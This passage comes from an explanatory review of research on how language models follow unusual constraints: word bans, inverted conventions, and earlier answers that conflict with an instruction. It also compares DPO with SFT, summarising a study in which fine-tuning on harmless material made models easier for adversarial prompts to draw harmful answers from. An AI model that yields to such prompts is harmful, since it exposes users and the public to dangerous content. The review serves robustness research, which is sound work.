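| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 99% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 38% | 96% |
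| Qwen3 30B | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 99.7% |

When asked about vaccines, Qwen2.5 wrote 402 words in seven numbered steps. When the prompt also banned the word "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words.

The ten human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o. They scored comprehensiveness 17% lower for Mistral, 27% lower for Llama 3.1 and 47% lower for Qwen2.5. Their correctness scores fell less than half as much, which suggests that the models mainly left things out.

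The count of factual claims is weaker evidence than it looks, because any second answer to the same question will include somewhat different facts. GPT-4o listed the claims in unconstrained answers to eight of the prompts and checked which ones also appeared in the constrained answers. On average, 57% reappeared for Llama, 54% for Mistral and 38% for Qwen. Under the list ban, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its unconstrained ones and lost only 3% in comprehensiveness, yet just 59% of the original claims reappeared. A rate near 60% may therefore be normal even without a constraint, but the study reports no comparison between two unconstrained answers to test this. If it is normal, the claim count shows a clear loss only for Qwen.

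Ordinary business instructions had similar effects. Asking for a professional tone lowered comprehensiveness by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen, and asking for hedged claims lowered it by about 26% for both. When Qwen was told to skip greetings and start directly, its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113 and its comprehensiveness fell by 40%. Some of this may be reasonable, since a user who wants no pleasantries may also want a short answer, but an 86% cut in response to a ban on the word "the" is harder to justify.

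### Does a ban break a template?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that tuning teaches a model a few fixed layouts for good answers. When a ban blocks words or punctuation that these layouts need, the model has no other way to give a full answer, so it writes a short one. Consistent with this, Llama opened its explanation of gradient descent with a bold heading when nothing was banned, but with a plain sentence under a ban. It also obeyed the colon ban only 66% of the time, because it often wrote headings such as "Step 1:".

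However, a ban can do similar damage even when it blocks almost nothing. Semicolons are rare in ordinary explanations, yet banning them lowered comprehensiveness by 26% for Llama and 42% for Qwen. Banning commas and colons together was barely worse than banning commas alone. Having any ban at all seems to make the model give a shorter kind of answer.

Adding a second restriction could even improve the answer. The comma ban alone lowered comprehensiveness by 71% for Qwen and 24% for Mistral, but when the prompt also banned lists, the losses were only 51% and 11%. The list ban included the sentence "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs", which specified the form to use as well as the one to avoid. This suggests that users could reduce the loss simply by naming the form they want alongside the ban, though the study did not test that directly.

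### Can the model write the longer answer?

The researchers also call the short answers a planning failure, meaning that the model could write a full answer under the ban but doesn't plan one. To test this, they had each model answer ten prompts freely and then rewrite its answers without commas or without "the". They measured how much of the original length remained.

| | Ban in the original prompt | Free answer, then rewrite |
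|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Llama and Mistral can clearly produce long text under these bans. Qwen recovered well without "the" (from 16% to 79%) but only partly without commas (from 9% to 40%), so it may also have trouble writing comma-free prose. The experiment doesn't show that planning alone made the difference, because only the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive. Adding that instruction to the original prompt would show how much the separate draft contributed.

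Another possibility is that long text without commas is so unlike ordinary writing that models avoid it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this with *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. For the base version of Llama, the ordinary answers had a perplexity of 1.8, the long rewrites 2.0 and the short answers 2.5, so the long rewrites were not especially improbable. For Mistral, though, the short answers were more predictable than the long rewrites (2.2 versus 2.8), so this test doesn't rule out the explanation for every model.

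Evidence for planning comes from *probes*, simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal activity. The researchers recorded each model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, and trained a probe to predict the length of the answer. They used 40 prompts, each in three versions: with no ban, with a ban on commas, and with a ban on "the". They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The best probes reached 0.51 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen2.5. Across five models, $R^2$ was higher where the bans did more damage.

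A probe could get these scores just by detecting whether the prompt contains a ban. Suppose a ban shortens answers by $\Delta$ words on average, and lengths otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Since two-thirds of the prompts contain a ban, a probe that detects bans and nothing else would reach

$$R^2 = \frac{\tfrac{2}{9}\Delta^2}{\tfrac{2}{9}\Delta^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 60$, $R^2$ is 0.38 if bans remove 100 words and 0.85 if they remove 300, so it would rise as bans remove more words even if the model had planned nothing. Qwen's probe already reached 0.77 at the earliest layer tested, which also fits the probe simply detecting the ban. A better test would be to predict length among prompts that all contain the same ban.

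### How much of the loss comes from tuning?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning causes the collapse, because the base versions of three models showed only small, inconsistent effects. The table gives GPT-4o's average comprehensiveness scores out of 10, without and with a ban.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.8 → 6.2 (+7%) | 9.0 → 4.7 (−48%) |
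| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 → 5.9 (−8%) | 8.9 → 6.6 (−26%) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.0 → 5.3 (−11%) | 8.3 → 6.8 (−17%) |

The base models had less quality to lose because their answers were often repetitive or disorganised even without a ban, and the researchers suggest that some bans forced them into more focused prose. Under the bans, the instruct versions of Llama and Mistral still scored higher than their base versions did without any ban. Only Qwen's instruct model fell below its base model, which is the strongest sign that tuning did harm. These comparisons are approximate, because GPT-4o scored each answer relative to the other one in its pair and never compared a base model's answer with an instruct model's.

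The base models also had losses that the averages don't show. Banning "the" lowered comprehensiveness by 23% for the base Llama and 24% for the instruct version. For Mistral, the base model lost slightly more than the instruct version (24% versus 20%). The base averages for Llama and Qwen are held up mainly by the two bans on lists, which improved those base models' answers by 12% to 28%. Without those two bans, the average losses would be about 14% for the base Llama and 27% for its instruct version, and 11% and 21% for the Mistral pair. Qwen's base model would still show a small gain, while its instruct model would lose about 53%.

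A bigger problem is that the base models may look robust only because they ignored the bans. The instruct versions of Llama and Qwen obeyed them 94% and 96% of the time on average, but the paper gives no such figures for the base models. Base models treat an instruction as text to continue, so low compliance is quite plausible. A fair comparison would include only answers that obeyed the ban.

The probes don't settle the question either. They failed on the base models, with an $R^2$ of −4.04 for Llama and −0.59 for Qwen (a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average). The paper calls this result unambiguous, but it rests on only 30 base-model samples, compared with 120 for each instruct model. A probe with thousands of inputs and so few examples can easily fit noise and then predict badly. If the bans barely changed the length of base models' answers, there was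 also less for a probe to predict.

Tuning very likely made Qwen more fragile, and probably did the same to Llama and Mistral, to a lesser degree. The comparison can't show which stage of tuning was responsible. SFT could teach the model the layouts, and preference tuning could then make it rely on them more. Researchers could find out by testing OLMo 3's checkpoints with the same bans.

### When models ignore the constraint

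*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow instructions that contradict common practice in training data. Its eight types of request reverse conventions that people follow when writing SFT examples, such as giving correct answers and using lists for advice. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and model judges score the responses. The table shows English scores for two versions of Qwen3-235B. The "thinking" version writes out reasoning before its response.

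| Type of request | Example | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question whose options are all wrong | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| Intentional flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typos | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Unconventional format | Ten tips without a list or separate paragraphs | 21.7 | 57.9 |
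| Deliberate errors | Ten easy questions, with exactly five answered correctly | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Misleadingly familiar problem | How far two runners went on a 400-metre path, given their speeds | 46.8 | 40.3 |
| Changed instructions | Several requests, all but the last withdrawn | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Counterfactual answers | A question about a passage that contains a false statement | 51.9 | 68.5 |

A model that follows ordinary constraints well may not follow unusual ones. The instruct version ranks fifth on IFEval, but on Inverse IFEval it ranks 15th according to Zhang and colleagues' text, or 13th according to their chart.

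More recent models show a similar mismatch between general ability and constraint following. The Allen Institute for AI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% on IFBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on an index of general ability.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to "cognitive inertia" from training, but they tested no base models or intermediate checkpoints. This explanation guided the benchmark's design, and the scores alone can't confirm it. It fits some instruction types better than others. A capable model can easily write ten tips in a single paragraph, so a score of 21.7 seems to reflect habit. Planting an exact number of typos, however, also requires careful counting. Claude Opus 4 broke the spelling convention as instructed but miscounted,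 writing four misspellings in a sentence that should have had three.

One of Claude's errors on a faulty question is better evidence of habit. Claude had to find the weight of an empty cup, given its weight when full of water and its weight after two-thirds of the water was poured out. It correctly calculated 75 grams and noticed that this was not among the options, but then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value". Claude could detect the fault but still picked an option, as multiple-choice questions normally require.

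The models also did much better with repeated attempts. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question and counted only the best, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher. They take this as a sign that the tasks are within the models' abilities. That seems right, but the test is generous. If a model has a probability $p$ of passing on each attempt, its chance of passing at least once in 32 attempts is

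$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

This reaches 90% when $p$ is only 7%. Errors by the judge also add up. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of failed responses independently each time, a model that always failed would still pass 48% of questions. The result shows that the model can produce suitable responses, but a user who asks once may rarely see them.

The constraint on code comments is an exception among the unusual constraints. Every model scored above 60 on it in English, and Qwen's instruct version matched the best thinking models. People often ask for code without comments, so this request may not be unusual enough to cause trouble.

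### Small models that give the usual answer

A model that ignores an unusual instruction can still look accurate if researchers score it against the usual answer. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) measured how often instruct models from the Qwen3.5 family ignore such instructions. They asked each model to do a task normally, then changed the instruction so that it had to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return twice the correct number. Their *failure rate* is the share of a model's correct answers under the normal instruction that it repeated under the changed one.

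Each cell below gives normal accuracy, then the failure rate, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Sentiment | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70%, 96% | 88%, 96% | 9%, 61% |
| 2 billion | 81%, 98% | 90%, 90% | 6%, 22% |
| 4 billion | 91%, 81% | 90%, 29% | 48%, 20% |
| 9 billion | 93%, 25% | 89%, 20% | 78%, 5% |
| 27 billion | 95%, 4% | 90%, 3% | 97%, 18% |

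Small models gave the usual answer regardless of the instruction. On sentiment tasks, accuracy with normal instructions was nearly the same at every size, but the failure rate fell from 96% to 3% as model size increased. Farajidizaji and Raina say that a habit taught in post-training can't fully explain the failures, because the models share a post-training recipe. Larger models seem better able to override the habit. The study included no base models, so it can't show how much of the habit came from tuning rather than pretraining.

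The lower failure rates in arithmetic are hard to interpret. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems under the normal instruction, so its 22% failure rate is based on very few cases. On another arithmetic dataset, the same model solved 40% of the problems and had a similar failure rate of 24%. But the measure counts any number other than the original answer as a success, so a model that tried to double the answer and got it wrong would score the same as one that doubled it correctly.

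The tasks were also scored differently. Reading and sentiment used forced choice, while arithmetic used free-form answers, so the small models' near-total failure on reading and sentiment might be less extreme in ordinary use.

The wording of the instruction also mattered, especially for medium-sized models. On sentiment in financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. Those figures are possible only if the model almost always obeyed the instruction under one wording and ignored it at least 80% of the time under another. The model could evidently reverse its answers, so some of its failures must have come from not acting on the instruction.

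### When earlier answers contradict the instruction

Models can also abandon an instruction because the conversation contains a different pattern. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told 13 instruct models to behave in one way, such as answering every question with "USA". They then inserted 1 to 50 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered "EU", and checked what the model wrote next. Other tests required full responses, such as a Russian translation of each question after a series of French translations.

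With fixed phrases, the share of responses that followed the instruction averaged 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, 49% for Claude Opus 4.6, 10% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning and 1% for Qwen3 235B. Models were usually more robust with full responses, and GPT-5.2 followed those instructions 57% of the time. Scores on a difficult science benchmark did not reliably predict which models would resist the pattern.

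Pretraining teaches models to continue patterns, so tuning might be expected to help when an instruction conflicts with one. Camassa and Shiller tested three checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B and found that tuning after SFT did help. On full responses, the SFT checkpoint followed the instruction 4% of the time. Adding DPO raised this to 22%, and RLVR made no further difference. After a single contradictory exchange, the SFT checkpoint followed the instruction 30% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 94%. Preference tuning seems to have made this model more attentive to its instructions, though its effect may differ for models facing a word ban.

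Tuning can also make a model favour certain content. In tests with fixed phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions that matched its trained values or known facts, such as always saying "I love being helpful". It followed 6% when the instruction and the pattern swapped places and it had to say "I hate being helpful" or "The earth is flat". In tests with full responses, the gap between the two conditions was one point, so this preference does not affect every kind of task.

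Following the pattern can be reasonable, since a user who has received dozens of French translations without complaining may well have written "Russian" by accident. When Camassa and Shiller told Gemma 3 12B that they had written the earlier answers themselves, it followed the instruction 54% of the time, up from 14%. Four other models also improved, which suggests that models partly treat earlier answers as evidence of what the user wants. Llama 3.3, however, fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attribute this to noise from small samples, but such a large drop probably has another cause.

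Even a short pattern can affect how a model responds to a rule. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that when a single sentence came between a word's redefinition and the model's response, the models' behaviour depended on how that sentence related to the redefinition.

### Does thinking first help?

Thinking usually helps with unusual constraints. On Inverse IFEval, Qwen3-235B's thinking version scored more than 35 points higher than the instruct version on unconventional formats and deliberate errors. The two versions may also differ in training, but Zhang and colleagues found that a single model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, scored higher with thinking switched on than off.

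Camassa and Shiller found that, on full responses, switching on reasoning raised the share of instructions followed from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes 4 70B. This is good evidence that at least some failures come from answering too quickly, since the models could already follow the instructions.

The main exception is questions where every option is wrong. On these, the thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B did much worse than their instruct versions, in both English and Chinese. GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before answering but had the highest English score on these questions (65.9), so thinking itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The Qwen models may instead have learned from reinforcement learning that every question has an answer that earns a reward.

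Nobody appears to have tested thinking models on the word bans. If short answers result from poor planning, thinking should help a lot, because a model could draft a full answer and then rewrite it without commas. Farajidizaji and Raina switched thinking off for all their models, which might also fail less often if they could work out the usual answer first and then change it.

Reasoning can still lead a model away from the instruction. After 43 French translations, Hermes inferred that the user must have meant French and continued in French, which was a defensible guess. In another conversation, it identified the earlier "EU" answers as wrong and concluded that every answer from then on should be "USA", but then answered "EU".

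## Does preference tuning improve on supervised fine-tuning?

Preference tuning can teach a model to follow constraints better than SFT does, but the result depends heavily on how the developer chose the rejected responses. DPO tends to help when the two responses in a pair differ mainly in the quality the developer wants to teach. Otherwise, it may have no effect or do worse than SFT. The comparisons below cover constraints, rewordings, harmful requests and general ability. None used misspelt or scrambled instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about typos.

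### What a rejected response adds

A supervised fine-tuning example contains only a good response, and training weights all of its tokens equally. If the prompt bans commas, a summary that follows the ban gives no sign that the missing commas matter. A preference pair can include both that summary and one with commas, and label the one with commas as worse.

DPO compares the total log-probabilities of the two summaries. If both begin with the same 30 tokens, those tokens add equally to both totals and cancel out, so training acts on the model from the point where one summary has a comma and the other doesn't. Later tokens don't cancel exactly, even if the wording is the same, because the text before them differs.

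Most of this precision is lost when two different models write the responses. Almost every token then differs, and the responses vary in length, layout and vocabulary as well as in their use of commas.

### One pair in numbers

In the earlier comma pair, $y_w$ is the summary that obeys the ban and $y_l$ is the one that breaks it. The difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, $\Delta$, is how much the log-probability of $y_w$ has risen relative to that of $y_l$ since training began.

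With $\Delta = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the reward margin is $\beta\Delta = 0.5$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$, down from 0.693 at the start. The gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which sets how strongly the pair affects training, has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. The pair therefore keeps about three-quarters of its original influence, even though the obedient summary has become 148 times ($e^5$) more probable relative to the other one.

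Very different changes in the model can produce these same numbers.

| Change in log-probability, $y_w$ | Change in log-probability, $y_l$ | Probability of $y_w$ | Probability of $y_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | 148 times higher | unchanged |
| +1 | −4 | 2.7 times higher | 55 times lower |
| −2 | −7 | 7.4 times lower | 1,097 times lower |

In the last row, the model has become less likely to write the obedient summary, but this lowers the DPO loss just as much. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which may also contain commas. The SFT loss on $y_w$ would have risen by 2, so adding an SFT term to the DPO loss is one way to discourage this drop in probability.

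The last row is a realistic case. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of what models learn from preference pairs, cites earlier findings that DPO often works more by making rejected responses less likely than by making preferred ones more likely. This may be partly because a token's log-probability changes with its score at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The same change in score therefore changes the log-probability of an unlikely token more, and a rejected response becomes easier to suppress as it becomes less likely. A growing margin is weak evidence that a model now writes the preferred response, as Menezes and colleagues found with refusals.

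### Pairs built around a missing constraint

One way to keep a preference pair focused on a constraint is to have the same model write both responses but hide part of the instruction for the second. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits an instruction into its separate constraints, removes some at random, and turns both the full and reduced sets back into ordinary sentences. The model responds to each version, and the response to the full instruction becomes the preferred one. During training, both responses appear under the full instruction.

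None of the four steps checks whether the preferred response obeys the instruction. In the example illustrated in *MuSC*, the instruction is to write a four-line poem about night, with five words per line and no reference to the moon or stars. The preferred poem breaks this instruction by beginning "Moonlight glows on still lakes". The rejected poem is worse because it mentions stars and has only three lines, but a model would learn little from this pair about the ban on the moon.

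Huang and colleagues built pairs from 2,000 existing instructions and trained two instruct models on the pairs. They then tested each model on a separate benchmark, CFBench, using GPT-4o to judge what share of the constraints the model satisfied.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 64% | 74% |
| SFT | 56% | 72% |
| I-SHEEP (SFT on the model's own filtered answers) | 67% | 77% |
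| MuSC | 69% | 79% |

The very poor plain SFT result is probably not a fair test of SFT. On another benchmark, the SFT model's responses were about 40% shorter than before training, while the MuSC model's were 4% shorter, which suggests that the two trained on quite different answers. I-SHEEP is a better comparison because its training answers, like MuSC's, come from the model itself. It scored within two points of MuSC for both models. MuSC had a clearer advantage on FollowBench, a second constraint benchmark. It raised Qwen2's score for meeting every constraint from 59.8% to 62.7%, while I-SHEEP lowered it to 55.5%.

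*MuSC* also weights tokens instead of treating them equally, as DPO does. A token's weight depends on how much less certain the model becomes about it when the constraints are missing or restored. The weights improved scores on general requests, but Llama satisfied 69% of CFBench constraints with or without them, so its gain in constraints satisfied seems to come from the preference pairs themselves. Developers can build pairs in the same way for conflicts with standing rules.

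### A strong model's answer beside a weak one's

Olmo 3's preference data pairs a large model's preferred response with a tiny model's rejected one. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the preferred responses alone, the model got worse on every task they tested, but running DPO on the pairs improved it beyond the original SFT checkpoint.

The researchers suspect that the preferred responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from, so imitating them made the model worse. The model could still learn what makes a response better by comparing a mediocre response with a bad one. DPO also provided a better starting point for RLVR than SFT alone, although the SFT model nearly caught up on some tests that the reinforcement learning targeted directly. Since imitation and contrast were tested with the same preferred responses, this comparison is the clearest evidence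 here that contrast can teach a model something imitation can't. However, it concerns general ability, not robustness to faulty instructions.

This way of building pairs doesn't always work. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested it on the prompts that the OLMo team had used for DPO on the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Many models had written the original responses, and a model judge had ranked them. Curci and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from one larger and one smaller model, and repeated the experiment with several pairs of models.

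| | IFEval | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B after SFT | 61.6% | 38.8% |
| DPO, many models and a judge | +7.8 points | +4.8 points |
| DPO, one pair of models (average) | −0.3 points | −0.1 points |

Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as quality. Suppose the larger model shows some habit, such as using bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that habit, and guessed when it didn't separate the responses, would identify the preferred response with accuracy

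$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's use bullet points, bullet points identify the preferred response 75% of the time. Collecting more responses from the same two models doesn't lower this accuracy. The same formula applies to the behavior the developer wants to teach. If the larger model obeys constraints 80% of the time and the smaller one 60%, obedience identifies the preferred response only 60% of the time, so bullet points are the more reliable clue.

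The actual data contained strong cues to which response was preferred. When Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the preferred response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs barely differed in length, but their formatting still distinguished preferred from rejected responses. On school mathematics, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text and hash signs separated the two with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another. Training on single pairs also produced reward accuracy about 27 points higher, without better benchmark results.

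Preference tuning could easily make a model worse at following unusual constraints. If the preferred responses nearly always have headings and the rejected ones don't, DPO rewards headings regardless of the instruction. This would strengthen the formatting habits that the model has to break when an instruction bans punctuation or lists.

Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. This raised IFEval scores by 6 to 9 points for three of the four models they trained, although average gains remained well below those from the judged data. The variety of responses may not explain all of the improvement, because they sorted the nine models into tiers partly by IFEval score, so the preferred responses came from models known to follow constraints better.

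### When the rejected response is nearly right

A model may follow an instruction but fail on a slightly different version of it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by adding nine close variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a compatible extra requirement that doesn't count towards the score, and three change the task or the constraint. For example, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words might become one for around 450 words. Each prompt and its nine variants form a group, and *reliable@10* is the share of groups in which the model passes all ten prompts.

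| | Original prompts passed | All ten variants passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% |

Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass ten prompts instead of one. A model that passed each prompt independently 92.1% of the time would pass all ten only 44% of the time ($0.921^{10}$), so Llama's 71% means that its failures cluster in certain groups. A better baseline is how often a model passes the *same* prompt ten times when its responses vary at random. Llama did this for 85.6% of prompts, so changing the prompt seems to cause extra failures. But Dong and colleagues asked for some variants to be harder than the original, so not all of these failures come from sensitivity to small changes.

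To make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more reliable, the researchers then collected about 6,600 further variants of IFEval prompts, sampled 16 responses to each from Llama-3.3-70B, and fine-tuned Qwen on the responses that passed. This SFT raised its all-ten score from 34.8% to over 45%, while the same amount of SFT on a general instruction dataset lowered it slightly. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tasks, because the training and test variants came from the same original prompts and the researchers removed only exact duplicates.

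Training with DPO on the same prompts worked less well than SFT. Dong and colleagues suggest this happened because the rejected responses were partly right. A response that meets two constraints and misses a third still contains a lot of good behaviour, but DPO makes the whole response less likely. They present the result as exploratory and draw no conclusion about which method is best.

A simpler problem may be that when none of the 16 responses failed, they used the longest one as the rejected response. Llama passed the original versions of these prompts ten times out of ten in 85.6% of cases, so even with harder variants and more samples, a large share of the training pairs probably contained no failure. Such pairs teach the model to be brief, which is wrong for requests with a minimum word count. They also used the same learning rate for both methods, which may not have suited DPO.

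Partly right responses can't be the whole explanation. *Decomposing the Delta* trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on mathematics, using every combination of correct and incorrect answers, including pairs where both were correct or both were wrong. The correctness of the final answer affected what the model learned but was not the main factor, and the quality of the reasoning seemed to matter a great deal. A rejected response can therefore have merits and still be useful for training, as long as the preferred response is better in a way worth learning.

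### Six objectives and growing budgets

The amount of training also affects the comparison. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned five instruct models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on harmless material, and then measured how often adversarial prompts could get harmful answers from them. The material covered school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They compared six objectives:

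- SFT.
- DPO, with unsafe responses among the rejected ones.
- *Odds ratio preference optimization* (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss.
- KL-regularized fine-tuning, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference model.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control token such as "safe" before each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model might link that behaviour to the request and not show it elsewhere.

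The objectives differed little in robustness after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training. After 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, models trained with SFT or DPO had become noticeably easier to attack, while ORPO and KL regularization limited the loss of robustness. ORPO produced the most robust models at large token budgets, but their task performance was lower. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 60.0% of problems with ORPO and 73.5% with inoculation prompting.

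A test of dark personality traits such as narcissism gave a similar result. SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting increased the models' agreement with such traits at large budgets, whereas ORPO and KL regularization produced no measurable change.

The averages across all budgets and attacks are less clear. The results for Llama mostly overlapped, and on mathematics KL regularization had the worst average robustness of the six methods. The evidence for KL regularization comes from how vulnerability grew with more training. The penalty also had a weight of only 0.001, so it may have constrained the model very little.

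Although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed, DPO and ORPO used unsafe rejected responses that were not in the SFT data. DPO's poor result is more surprising because its training data marked unsafe responses as worse. ORPO used such pairs too, and the obvious difference is its SFT term, which keeps the preferred response from becoming less likely. The paper's DPO loss also omits the reference model and compares the two responses' probabilities directly. If the training code did the same, nothing in the loss kept the model close to its starting point, and the result may not apply to standard DPO.

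These budgets are small by ordinary standards. Each of Curci and colleagues' DPO runs processed 128,000 pairs of responses, which would come to many millions of tokens. Still, the study shows that a comparison after very brief training can miss differences that appear later.

### Misleading cues in the training data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, studied faulty training data rather than faulty instructions. They planted *spurious cues*, patterns that accompany good answers in training but don't make them good. In one dataset, the preferred answers to questions about a document always contained a date. The cue affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

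They trained three Llama instruct models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) using SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that needs only a good or bad label for each response. The table shows average accuracy on normal test questions when the cue was in 10% and then 90% of the training data.

| Task and cue | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, certain words in good answers | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
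| Mathematics, all answers between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Documents, a date in good answers | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Documents, good answers only from late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Documents, "no answer" always preferred | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Writing with a three-word vocabulary in training | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

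Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is better for mathematics and SFT is better for questions about documents. DPO also looks more stable, since its accuracy never changed by more than about 3 points, whereas SFT's accuracy collapsed when most of its training answers were "no answer".

But DPO may have been stable because it barely changed the models. The SFT runs went through the data three times at a learning rate of 0.00002, while the DPO runs went through it once at 0.000003, less than a sixth as high. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 79% or 80% on mathematics in all four conditions, and average accuracy on document questions was about 31% for every dataset with the weaker cue. We would expect such similar scores if DPO had changed the models very little, but the study gives no scores for the untrained models to check this against. If DPO did change them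 very little, that would limit the harm from bad data, but it might also limit the benefit from good data.

The two remaining tasks combined several writing constraints, such as a maximum sentence length and a required final word. Almost every model failed them, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the cues.

### Starting points, settings and kinds of robustness

DPO seems to add most when a model has not already been through preference tuning. Huang and colleagues applied *MuSC* to two Llama-3-8B checkpoints that had received only SFT, and the share of constraints satisfied rose from 54% to 66% for one and from 56% to 70% for the other. I-SHEEP, the SFT alternative, reached just 57% and 61% from the same checkpoints, so contrasting preferred and rejected responses was clearly more useful there. The instruct version gained only 5 points from *MuSC*. Gains also shrank as models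 got larger and better, from 10 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 2 points for the 32B version.

Olmo 3's successful DPO run started from an SFT checkpoint, while Dong et al., Shuieh et al. and Vennemeyer et al. all started from instruct models. This could explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Curci et al. also started from an SFT checkpoint, for OLMo 2, and single-pair data failed. The original data worked well with the same model and prompts, which suggests that the responses in the single-pair data caused the failure.

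Olmo 3 had succeeded with the same kind of single-pair data, but its responses contained long passages of reasoning, while Curci and colleagues switched reasoning off. A tiny model's reasoning probably contains many kinds of instructive errors, so a model trained on it with DPO would have more to learn than differences in length and formatting. Nobody has tested this directly.

Training settings unrelated to the preference pairs can also make preference tuning look worse than SFT. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the Olmo 3 preference data for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. The developers traced this to a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts and suits the higher learning rates of earlier training stages. DPO changed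 the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on, but only 5% with it off. With it off, DPO made responses more helpful without harming the model's reasoning.

The studies also use "robustness" to mean different things. Passing ten variants of a prompt requires precision about word counts and formats, while resisting adversarial prompts requires the model to refuse. A model can improve at one and get worse at the other. The clearest benefit of DPO is still Camassa and Shiller's result with OLMo 3.1, which followed its instructions more often after DPO when earlier answers in the conversation contradicted them. Testing whether DPO also helps with typos would require training copies of one SFT checkpoint further, one with SFT and one with DPO, using the same preferred responses for both, and comparing how much each version's performance drops when the instructions are misspelt.

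## What happens when an instruction conflicts with a rule already in force?

Instruct models usually follow a developer's rule when a user asks them to break it, but they break it more often when the conflicting instruction appears inside a document or web page. Training on examples of these conflicts makes models much better at following the rule. Most experiments change the training data along with the training objective, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the objective.

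### The order of authority

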